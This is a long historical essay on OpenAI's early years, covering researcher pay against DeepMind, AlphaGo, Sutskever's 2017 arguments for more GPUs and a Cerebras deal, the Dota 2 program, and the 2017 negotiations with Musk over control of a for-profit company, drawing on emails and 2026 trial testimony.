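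On the 21st Brockman wrote to Musk for guidance on individual offers. The founding team now earned $275,000 a year, including the $100,000 rise that followed the rumour of DeepMind's counteroffers, and also received stock in Y Combinator's start-ups. New recruits would get $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, payable in cash or in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. The Y Combinator stock could not be sold for eight years. Brockman discounted its value by 20% for each year of waiting, so a $125,000 bonus today corresponded to about $750,000 after eight years. He thought the larger number sounded "a lot more impressive" but admitted that the stock was hard to value exactly.

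He then listed what other employers were paying or offering:

| Employer | Researcher | Pay per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | John Schulman | $250,000 | Offer, everything included |
| OpenAI | Founding team | $275,000 plus stock | Current salary |
| OpenAI | New recruits | $300,000 | Salary and target bonus |
| Apple | Not named | $550,000, presumably plus stock | Offers |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 | Current pay, $600,000 of it in stock |
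| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 | Current pay, much of it in stock |
| Facebook | Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million | Spoken offer, no letter |

DeepMind's offer is the lowest on the list. Schulman thought he could easily have negotiated it up to $300,000, which would only have matched OpenAI's package for new recruits. Facebook's offer to Zaremba was five times as high. This doesn't fit well with the "massive counteroffers" that Altman had heard were coming in December, though one undated figure for one researcher isn't enough to disprove the rumour.

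Google could also bid for researchers through its other laboratory, Google Brain, and it had bid high for Sutskever. Brockman worried about what would happen when Google "starts throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". The Verge's *Inside Elon Musk's messy breakup with OpenAI* cites a later report that Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, and Sutskever said he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk described the contest for Sutskever as "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other", referring to Hassabis, and said Sutskever "went back and forth". Sutskever had been working at Google Brain rather than DeepMind, so Musk seems to have regarded any bid from Google as DeepMind's.

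Brockman was asking about two candidates, neither of whom worked at DeepMind. Goodfellow was at Google Brain, where Brockman considered him the best researcher, and Tulloch was at Facebook. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about a pay cut of around $500,000 a year. Goodfellow cared less about money but wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman asked whether to hold firm on the two offers, and whether a nearly flat salary scale still made sense.

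Musk answered shortly after midnight, "Let's go higher." He wrote that OpenAI had to get the best people in the world or it would "get whipped by Deepmind". DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", he wrote, and it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He added that it was obviously making major progress, "and well they should, given the talent level over there". Brockman replied twelve minutes later that he had read Musk loud and clear.

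Musk had the figures right. He feared DeepMind because of what it might build, and OpenAI could need to outbid Facebook to hire someone who would help it compete with DeepMind. But he turned a practical question about two salaries into one about who would rule the world, and after that Brockman could hardly argue for spending less. Musk also didn't address a detail in Brockman's email that counted against paying more. Brockman named Alex Graves as one of the two best scientists OpenAI didn't have, and described him as "a DeepMind loyalist". DeepMind evidently kept some of its people by means other than pay, and OpenAI couldn't hire them just by offering more.

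Goodfellow joined OpenAI the following month, then returned to Google about a year later. Tulloch stayed at Facebook.

### AlphaGo

Musk didn't specify what progress he meant, but DeepMind had just announced, on 27 January 2016, that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to none. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one in Seoul. Many experts had expected this to take another decade.

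The methods that worked for chess had worked poorly for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by checking them all. DeepMind trained a neural network on some 30 million positions from games between skilled human players to learn which moves such players would consider. The researchers then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself and reinforcing the moves that led to wins. They trained a second network to estimate who was likely to win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead only along the moves that the first network rated highly, and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions.

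The result was alarming to anyone inclined to Musk's view, since DeepMind had reached a famous goal years ahead of schedule. Sutskever was better placed than most to judge what it meant, because he had contributed to AlphaGo while at Google and co-wrote the paper describing it. Almost all the problems on his February list remained unsolved. AlphaGo couldn't apply its skill at Go to any other game, and it couldn't understand language. The win was strong evidence that DeepMind could combine good ideas with a lot of computing power, but much weaker evidence that it would have a general mind by 2019. None of the founders' published emails from that spring discusses the match.

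AlphaGo raised the standard for the attention-getting result that Musk wanted from OpenAI by the autumn. In its 2016 tax return, OpenAI listed among its accomplishments a test version of Gym (its toolkit for comparing learning programs), "nearly half a dozen comprehensive research papers", a conference and a new safety team. This was respectable for a first year but unlikely to attract as much attention from researchers worldwide as AlphaGo had.

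### December 2016: the nonprofit as a handicap

By the end of the year Musk was concerned that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" with DeepMind, which he said was "moving very fast". He wrote this to associates at Neuralink, his new company developing brain implants, in an email that became Exhibit 559. He added that making OpenAI a nonprofit might "in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the "Sense of urgency is not as high."

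Musk had cited DeepMind in February to justify higher salaries, and was now citing it to question OpenAI's legal form. His doubt came before early 2017, when OpenAI says it realised it would need billions of dollars for computers, and he doesn't mention money in the lines The Verge quotes. OpenAI's access to computers had improved during the year. Nvidia's chief executive had promised it one of the first units of a new supercomputer, and in September Microsoft had offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million.

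He didn't explain why a nonprofit would be slower. The most likely reason is that shareholders gain if their company wins, and OpenAI's researchers owned no shares in OpenAI. The founders had arranged this deliberately by offering stock in other companies instead, though Musk had complained in November 2015 that the Y Combinator stock muddied incentives. Shares in OpenAI might have made the researchers work faster, but would also have given them a financial stake in releasing whatever they built.

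The gap also had simpler explanations, since DeepMind was six years old, OpenAI was only one, and Musk had been mostly absent. He had told Birchall in July that he'd had "very little bandwidth to think about the company". His criticism was tentative, and he sent it to people who didn't run OpenAI. But when he discussed the structure with Brockman the following July, he said, by Brockman's account, that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on".

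## Summer 2017: counting Google's computers

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that big computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than good ideas. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months, and that without them it couldn't complete its projects "even in theory". GPUs are the chips researchers use to train neural networks.

That email was the first in a series of fortnightly updates to Musk. Sutskever made the case at greater length on 12 July, in an email titled "The business of building AGI". He estimated how many GPUs Google owned and proposed a way to overtake it. OpenAI published this email and the June one in December 2024.

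### One big experiment instead of many

A laboratory can use its computers to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly. In the June update Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until shortly before then, a large cluster hadn't helped with that, because nobody could split a single experiment efficiently across many machines. If one machine needed 100 days to train a network, a company with 100 machines could train 100 networks at once, but it would still wait 100 days for each. For this reason, Sutskever wrote, "an academic lab could compete with Google".

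Work by many groups had changed this. Researchers could now link hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors (CPUs) to run an experiment 100 times as big in about the same time. The company in the example could finish its 100-day job in roughly a day, or take on a job 100 times as large, while a university with one machine could do neither. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

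Musk thanked him 13 minutes later. The next morning he proposed finding "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

In July Sutskever offered two examples. Facebook had trained a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using up to 256 GPUs, and training speed had risen almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. This directly supported what he had written in June. Google had used about 100 times the usual computing power to find the best design for a classifier, a job that normally takes a lot of researchers' time. If machines could do part of that work, that weakened his 2016 argument for putting people first.

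### Seven to ten days

Sutskever also had a theory of why hardware limits discovery. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, and he attributed this to human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep everything about it in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. In his view, the largest model a laboratory can train in about ten days therefore limits what it can discover.

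He compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness can't make up for an accelerator that is too small. Neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had seemed to fail for decades until computers became fast enough. He suggested that slow computers might have caused all of the field's past failures.

After arguing that fast computers are necessary, he made the much stronger claim that, given enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He listed several ideas that were still missing, including transfer learning (using what a system knows about one thing to learn another), how to make a system curious, and how to get it to look for underlying causes as a scientist does. Transfer learning had also been on his list in February 2016, but he now expected enough hardware to lead to the missing ideas.

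The pattern he described is weak evidence for that. If researchers always enlarge their models until training takes about a week, nearly all their successes and failures will come from week-long runs, even if a lack of ideas is what limits progress. The record of neural networks since 2012 is better evidence, but it shows that an old idea worked once computers were powerful enough, not that powerful computers lead people to new ideas.

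Sutskever's email was about how hardware sets the limits, but it also raised a shortage of people. He wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 80 by January 2018 and to 200 by January 2020, because OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas".

### The count

Google Brain had produced impressive results over the past year, Sutskever wrote, because it had ten to a hundred times as many GPUs as anyone else. His estimates, set against OpenAI's 600 GPUs and the 5,000 he wanted "ASAP", give these ratios:

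| Owner or use | Estimated GPUs | Multiple of OpenAI's 600 | Multiple of the planned 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 | 167 | 20 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 | 3–4 |
| DeepMind, rented from Brain for AlphaGo | 5,000 | 8 | 1 |

He gave no total for DeepMind, only an allocation of 50 GPUs per researcher. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, or about 11 for each of its 55 employees. After the purchase, with 5,000 GPUs and the 80 employees planned for January, it would have had about 62 per employee, slightly more than DeepMind gave each researcher. It would still have been far behind Google Brain.

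In Sutskever's account, DeepMind, the laboratory that caused Musk "extreme mental stress", had to borrow its computers. Sutskever had heard that when people at Google Brain ran neural networks, "it eats up everyone's quotas at DeepMind". Google could have moved machines between the two laboratories at any time, which is a good reason to count them together, as Musk tended to do.

Sutskever didn't say where the figures came from. He had worked at Google Brain until the end of 2015 and probably still had friends there, but he gave round numbers and began the story about quotas with "Apparently", so he may have been relying on estimates and hearsay. He also left out TPUs, the chips that Google designs for its own neural networks, so he may have understated Google's lead. It's unclear whether OpenAI's 600 included machines it rented from Microsoft.

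More seriously, the ratio of 167 to 1 overstates OpenAI's disadvantage in the summer of 2017 by Sutskever's own standard. He had written in June that the size and speed of a single experiment were what mattered. The largest linked cluster he mentioned in July for training one network had 256 GPUs, less than half as many as OpenAI already owned. Google Brain could have run about 390 experiments of that size at once and OpenAI only two, but he had said that running many experiments was much less useful. The total number of chips would matter more as researchers learned to link thousands of them, and OpenAI couldn't wait until then to start buying.

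### What it would cost

Sutskever estimated that going from 600 to 5,000 GPUs would cost no more than $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. The $12 million works out at about $2,700 for each of the 4,400 additional GPUs. Nvidia's best data-centre cards cost considerably more, so he was probably counting on cheaper ones.

The total of $17–18 million was more than OpenAI's 2016 revenue, but a nonprofit could raise it. Musk alone had agreed to give $20 million a year. At the same price, 100,000 GPUs would have cost about $270 million, a large sum for a charity but one that a few billionaires could easily afford.

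Sutskever expected OpenAI to need billions eventually because its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, though he wrote that he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He didn't give a growth rate. If spending started at $12 million and tripled every year, the total would pass $4 billion after six years and $13 billion after seven, which roughly fits his hope of reaching AGI in six to eight years.

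In its March 2024 post OpenAI wrote that the founders had understood in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". That July Sutskever estimated a total of less than $10 billion, though the last years of an exponential increase could well have cost billions each. Near-term estimates were also rising. By late August Sutskever and Brockman thought that the data centre they needed would alone cost $100 million, according to notes by Zilis in *OpenAI Email Archives*. In November Brockman wrote in his journal, which OpenAI published in 2026, that they needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders were worried instead about costs they expected in a few years, which depended on Sutskever's theory about hardware being right.

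### "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage"

The last item on Sutskever's July list was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years, as companies built chips that could do many calculations in parallel. At that rate, 1,000 of the chips available in 2019 would match all 100,000 of Google Brain's GPUs. OpenAI could therefore overtake Google without matching what it had already bought, by getting the best new chips, provided that Google couldn't get them too.

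He saw two ways of doing this. Someone whose name OpenAI has redacted said he could build a card with four chips within two years. Sutskever considered the card equivalent to a third-generation TPU, and thought that enough of them would put OpenAI "on an almost equal footing with Google". The other option was Cerebras, a young company whose design he thought was far ahead of both the card and Google's TPUs. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon into many chips, but Cerebras makes a single giant processor from the whole disc, so that data doesn't have to travel between chips. If the processors were real, Sutskever wrote, exclusive access to them "would put us far ahead of the competition".

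Brockman agreed, according to the technology site Glitchwire, which quotes a 2017 email shown at the trial in which he too wrote of an "overwhelming hardware advantage over Google". The wording is so close to Sutskever's that the site may have confused their emails. But it also reports Brockman's testimony that Cerebras was planning "the compute we thought we were going to need" and that Musk was open to a deal.

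This aim was more aggressive than the one OpenAI had stated publicly, which was for many people to have AI of about the same strength. Exclusive access to the best chips would have shut out universities and small laboratories as well as Google, and given OpenAI what Sutskever called "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

Such a lead could arguably make AGI safer, because a laboratory that is far ahead has time to stop and test its systems, as Scott Alexander's Dr. Good needed to do, and one that is only just ahead doesn't. This works only if the laboratory decides to use the time that way. Sutskever didn't make this argument in July. He introduced his list as what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", but the four items on it were the best results each year, more GPUs, more staff and the hardware advantage, and none concerned safety.

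The plan also would work only if Google had no good alternative, but Google was the only company in the contest that already designed its own chips.

The merger with Cerebras never happened. On 20 July Sutskever listed negotiating its terms and "more due diligence" among the next tasks. By September he and Brockman expected that any purchase of Cerebras would go through Tesla, and they objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission. Glitchwire attributes the failure to the founders' quarrel with Musk over control, while SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear why OpenAI had passed over the chips in 2017. OpenAI was still interested in special hardware. On New Year's Day 2018 Sutskever thanked Musk for pushing it to build its own, in a message The Verge lists among the exhibits.

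According to Glitchwire, Brockman and Altman both invested their own money in Cerebras in 2017 and didn't tell Musk. Brockman testified that the overlap "wasn't something on my mind". If Glitchwire is right, one of the people telling Musk that OpenAI needed Cerebras to beat Google stood to gain from a deal, although the technical case came from Sutskever, whom the site doesn't name as an investor. The investments came up at the trial because OpenAI eventually became a Cerebras customer, agreeing in January 2026 to buy $10 billion of computing capacity. By May, Fortune (2026) was valuing the agreement at more than $20 billion. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was planning to buy chips from Google as well, according to *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google's TPU chips alongside Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

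### A game and a borrowed algorithm

Musk also needed a reason to believe that OpenAI could use the machines well. OpenAI's best evidence was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI had started with a simplified one-on-one version of the game.

The program learned by self-play, competing against copies of itself. Sutskever called this "magical" in his June update because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner. The program therefore has to keep improving to win. He thought self-play might be a key path to AGI, since simple rules could produce very complicated strategies and researchers would get "something out of nothing".

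Dota also seemed to confirm his view of hardware. Brockman told the jury in 2026 that the first version, trained by his colleague Jakub Pachocki, used 16 CPU cores (processing units), and that every week the team doubled the number and the program became twice as good. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he said, according to The Verge's live notes on the trial (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). Six doublings would have brought 16 cores to 1,024, which fits Sutskever's remark in June that every Dota experiment used more than 1,000.

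Brockman was recalling this nine years later, as a defendant whose case relied on the need for compute, and the notes don't show how he measured "twice as good". The result was also about CPUs, which the team used to train what Sutskever called "extremely small" neural networks. Sutskever said OpenAI had enough CPUs. He was asking for GPUs because the full game would need much larger experiments, so he was extrapolating from Dota to a kind of training OpenAI hadn't yet tried on that scale.

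By 12 July the program had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked among the top 30 in North America, but people could still defeat it by "playing weirdly". Eight days later Sutskever reported that such tricks no longer worked. On 10 August it beat Sumail Hassan, a former world champion, in a private room at the game's annual championship in Seattle, according to Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion*. The next day it beat another former champion, known as Dendi, on the main stage. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) emphasised that the program had learned from scratch, without imitating people or searching through possible moves. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had done both.

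Musk tweeted that Dota was "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go" (Albanesius, 2017, *Elon Musk's OpenAI Bot Beats Pro Gamers*). That fairly describes the full game, but the program had played only the one-on-one version, which International Business Times pointed out gave it far fewer options to consider. In June, Sutskever had called this "the small 1v1 variant" and expected the five-player game to need experiments at least ten times as large. The win showed that a laboratory with 600 GPUs could get the world's attention, but it did not put OpenAI level with DeepMind, which had beaten the best human players at the complete game of Go.

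DeepMind was working on a different video game, presumably StarCraft II, and Brockman testified that it "had nothing" yet. According to Lopatto and Lawler, he said this had contributed to OpenAI's decision not to open-source its Dota technology. In January 2016 Sutskever had given safety as the reason for becoming less open in future, but eighteen months later OpenAI was holding back the Dota technology partly to protect its lead over DeepMind.

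In his update of 20 July, Sutskever also told Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" to produce its "parkour" results, in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles. He said DeepMind's own papers acknowledged this. The algorithm was an early version of proximal policy optimisation, a method of learning by trial and error that limits how much each training step changes the system's behaviour.

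Sutskever had reason to be proud that the leading laboratory had found OpenAI's algorithm worth using. But DeepMind had obtained it for free and could run it on Google's computers. If rivals can copy a published idea within months, good ideas alone won't keep a small laboratory ahead. Rivals can't copy hardware this way, which strengthens Sutskever's case for it.

### From chips to a company

Musk met Brockman on 13 July, the day after Sutskever's long email. That evening Brockman texted Zilis that, when asked about GPUs, Musk "said do what we need to do". Musk had therefore approved the immediate expansion without asking for any change to the nonprofit.

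Brockman wrote that they had discussed "the reverse merger idea a bit", apparently meaning that OpenAI would combine with the chip company Cerebras. Investors in a start-up expect shares or cash in return for their own shares, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer. But Brockman noted that the conversation had turned to OpenAI's structure "independent of cerebras". Musk said that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons". Musk had been wondering about the nonprofit form since December 2016, when he blamed it for a lack of urgency, and Sutskever's estimates now gave him a financial reason too. He was still seeking donations, though, and was about to go to a conference in Sun Valley to ask someone for one.

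On 20 July, Sutskever's list of coming work included "Designing the for-profit structure", directly above the merger terms. The next day, after Musk suggested that China's ambitions in AI were perhaps another reason to change course, Brockman set out a plan in three stages. OpenAI would remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become an "AI research + hardware for-profit" in 2018, and turn into a government project at a later date, which he marked with two question marks. Musk replied within the minute that he had "a tentative game plan".

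On the evening of 11 August, a few hours after the win over Dendi, Musk asked Brockman, Sutskever and Altman to meet or talk the following afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event."

Musk didn't say what the next step was or why a video game should trigger it. OpenAI presents the message as evidence that he wanted a for-profit, and after the exchanges of July it's hard to read differently. The most likely reason for the timing is that OpenAI could now show investors a result. Musk had been asking for an eye-catching one since February 2016, and Sutskever had told him in July that the need for money would grow "lockstep with increased magnitude of results". The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over who would own the company.

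## Autumn 2017: the fear of a DeepMind dictatorship turned on Musk

In July 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit company, largely to pay for hardware. They hadn't settled who would own or run it. Musk and Altman each wanted to be chief executive, and Brockman and Sutskever, who ran the laboratory from day to day, had to decide how much power to give them.

Musk expected to be in charge. In August Zilis wrote to Birchall about registering the new company, and The Verge quotes her explanation that "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely". She didn't yet know who would lead it, but she wrote that "Greg 100% doesn't want to run it."

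### Seven questions

Over the last weekend of August, Brockman and Sutskever talked through their doubts with Zilis. She summarized the conversation as seven unanswered questions and emailed them to Musk just after midnight on Monday the 28th, adding that she wasn't advocating any of it. *OpenAI Email Archives* has the full text.

Two of the questions were about control. Brockman and Sutskever asked whether Musk needed absolute control at the start, or would let the others overrule him if everyone else disagreed. They also asked how long his control would last. The only condition of theirs that Zilis called non-negotiable was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company would have to be distributed after the first two or three years, whatever had happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman by then.

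Three more questions concerned Musk's time. The two men would accept his having more control if he gave more time. They would also accept his giving little time, but only if he had little control, because they feared he would otherwise make decisions without knowing enough. They also hoped he would help with hardware, where they felt weak. The last two questions were how to divide the shares and how much money to raise. Brockman's instinct was to split the shares equally, and both men wanted to raise far more than $100 million.

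Zilis thought a deal was possible. Musk could have nearly full control if he worked five to ten hours a week, subject to an override in extreme cases and a guarantee that he would hold only minority control after two or three years. Brockman and Sutskever would each get somewhat more than a tenth of Musk's stake.

Such a time limit is a safeguard only if AGI takes longer than two or three years to build. Sutskever had estimated six to eight years in July, so the limit made sense to him. But in February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of success within two to three years would probably pass 10%. Anyone who believed that should also have worried about who would control OpenAI in its first years.

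Musk replied seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough."

Musk was also holding back money. Later in August, according to The Verge, Birchall told him that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly donation of $5 million and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes, but he kept paying the rent on OpenAI's building.

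### Shares and seats

The talks continued despite Musk's reply. In September Birchall sent him a tidied version of the division of shares "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". Musk would own 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, leaving 15.77% for employees. Brockman and Sutskever had moved a long way from an equal split, but each would still have had more than a fifth of Musk's stake, about twice what Zilis had thought would satisfy them.

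In its December 2024 post, OpenAI says Musk demanded the majority. It cites a text of 4 September, which it attributes to Zilis, that describes him as "fairly non-negotiable" on a share of 50–60%. Birchall's description of the table is consistent with this, since the two men could have offered Musk a majority because he insisted on it. Musk still objected to at least one of their proposals: "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this."

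According to OpenAI, Musk also said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 51.20% stake would be worth that much only if the company were valued at about $156 billion.

Board seats mattered more than shares, at least at first, because the board would hold the power. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. With half the seats, Musk could have blocked any decision but not passed one alone. Musk replied on 13 September that he should have the right to appoint four directors, through an investment round in which he would hold most of the shares. The other three founders would keep their seats, and the board would grow to 12 people, or to about 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

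His influence would shrink as it grew:

| Directors | Musk's four seats | All seven founders' and investors' seats |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 25% | 44% |

Musk worked out the last row himself. His four investor seats and the other founders' three came to 7/16 of the votes, two short of a majority. He called his own quarter "my min comfort level". He accepted that he could be outvoted even with all three founders behind him, writing that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

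In the same email, though, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and that this would "change quickly". Whether it changed depended largely on him. Under his rules, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. If his four appointees voted as he wished, Musk could have kept the board at seven and preserved his majority. Two of the other founders could also have vetoed a newcomer, but that too would have preserved Musk's majority. The same rule applied to removing directors, so nobody could have removed his appointees without his consent.

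Musk's shares offered a second route to control. The texts of 4 September include a question about when, if ever, the company would move to a "traditional board". Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so someone with 51.20% of the votes could choose most of them. The move might therefore have given Musk back the control he had lost on a larger board.

### Musk's case for control

Musk had some good reasons to want this much power. By Birchall's count, he had given OpenAI $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million so far in 2017, and he was going to lead the first investment round. According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, *The truth Elon left out*, he told the others that he needed full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past". He had complained since December 2016 that OpenAI lacked urgency compared with DeepMind, and one person in charge can usually decide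 faster than four. He also assured Sutskever that decisions by boards of good, smart people almost never come down to a single vote. That was a reason for the others not to worry about the count, but also for him not to insist on a fourth seat.

Altman told the jury in 2026 that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, Bloomberg reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman also recalled that the others asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk hadn't thought about it much but said maybe he should pass it to his children. OpenAI had given a similar account in January. Both accounts come from the side Musk was suing, and the published emails from 2017 don't mention his children.

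Brockman similarly told jurors that Musk turned down proposals to limit his authority, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026). In Lopatto and Lawler's notes on the trial, Brockman remembers Musk ending a meeting about a first for-profit proposal by saying he could start another AI company tomorrow: "One tweet is all it takes".

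By the middle of September they were nevertheless close to agreement. On a call that month Musk said the new company would be his "top priority" for the coming weeks. It was to be a B-corp, meaning here a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for shareholders but whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. He thought the nonprofit should "still exist in some form". Birchall registered the new company on 15 September as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., modelled on SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation. Two days earlier Musk had told Sutskever that he had "a really good feeling about this". Altman was more reserved, and Musk texted Zilis and others, "Still no word from Sam Altman btw."

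### The email of 20 September

On the afternoon of the 20th, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that he and Brockman had both signed, titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They had kept quiet about several important concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

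They assured Musk that they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves "easily firable", to work with him. But they objected that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", meaning sole control of AGI by one person or company. They used his fear of DeepMind as an argument against the plan, writing, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They concluded that it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

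Musk couldn't easily dismiss the fear of an AI dictatorship, because he had held it about DeepMind himself. Brockman later testified that Musk had brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "fixated" on him, according to AI Directory. Brockman and Sutskever objected to what Hassabis and Musk would each be able to do, without accusing either of planning a dictatorship. If that possibility justified founding a laboratory against DeepMind, it also justified not giving Musk the same power.

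Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They replied that during the negotiation he had shown them that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. For example, he had said that he hated being chief executive and would much rather not do it, but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. If he wouldn't let someone else have the title in 2017, he might find it even harder to give up control once the company was close to AGI. They expected that he might keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". On this view, the structure would be dangerous even if Musk was sincere, because nothing in it would hold him to his word if he changed his mind.

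Musk had also told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. This was largely true in 2017, when OpenAI had a few dozen researchers and 600 GPUs. If the two had walked out, Musk would have lost much of what he was paying for. They disagreed with him because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". By then the computers, the code and the trained systems would stay behind when a researcher left, and Musk could carry on without them. Sutskever had argued in a July email that with enough hardware the right algorithms would be found, which also suggested that individual researchers would be replaceable. Musk also wanted a promise not to poach staff, so anyone who left would have had trouble taking colleagues along. At best, leaving would have freed them from working for a dictator, but it would not have prevented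 the dictatorship.

They had a weaker answer to another objection, that refusing Musk might help Hassabis. They had told Musk that they were most likely to succeed if they joined forces. If OpenAI couldn't keep up without him, Google might end up alone with AGI, which a second company under Musk's control would at least have prevented. Their answer relied on one clause, "we can create some other structure that avoids this possibility". They didn't describe the structure or explain how it would raise the money. Further down, they told Altman that they didn't know how decisions about structure would play out "over the next month, year, or five years".

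They also took for granted that Hassabis was a danger, even though he answered to the management of Google, which owned DeepMind. As chief executive and majority shareholder, with control of most of the board seats, Musk would have had more formal power over OpenAI than Hassabis had over DeepMind.

Brockman and Sutskever also criticized themselves. In August they had called a limit on one-person control non-negotiable, but three weeks later they had nearly signed without one. They said they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had thought, "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

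### Altman's motives

They credited Altman with having "stood his ground" on long-term control when they were ready to ignore it, and called him a genuine counterbalance to Musk. But they said they hadn't been able to trust his judgement fully because "we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that training tries to minimize, so they meant that they couldn't tell what Altman was really after. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?"

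They didn't warn Altman that he might become a dictator, presumably because he would have had 11% of the shares and one seat. But their argument against Musk would apply to anyone with comparable control, including Altman if he ever gained it.

Musk replied to the email nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" whose donations were paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour, according to Internal Tech Emails, he added that this wasn't an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

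Musk didn't respond to the argument about dictatorship, but his complaint was reasonable. He had given more than $31 million to a charity and owned no part of it. Two people whose work he had funded had been negotiating for shares in its successor, and nothing stopped them from leaving to start a company with what they had learned. But Musk had registered the for-profit himself five days earlier, and he had been withholding his quarterly donation since August.

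Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But on the 22nd Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messaging inconsistent and at times childish, and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Brockman and Sutskever had told her they would like to continue with the nonprofit. They believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

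Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited Altman's one-line reply among the assurances of late 2017 and early 2018 when she refused to decide the case without a trial, according to the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). According to Brockman's notes of a conversation, by 6 November Altman was telling the other two that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". He said his views were weakly held.

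### Brockman's journal

Brockman had kept a journal on his laptop since 2010. He describes its style as "chain of thought" and its intended audience as "Myself" in Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, a Wall Street Journal column from May 2026. He also testified that the entries sometimes contradicted one another, so a single line doesn't prove he had a settled plan.

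Musk's lawyers emphasized the lines about money. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman wrote in 2017, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). With 11.01% of the shares, he would have needed the company to be worth about $9 billion. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026), he conceded in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "definitely mattered" to him.

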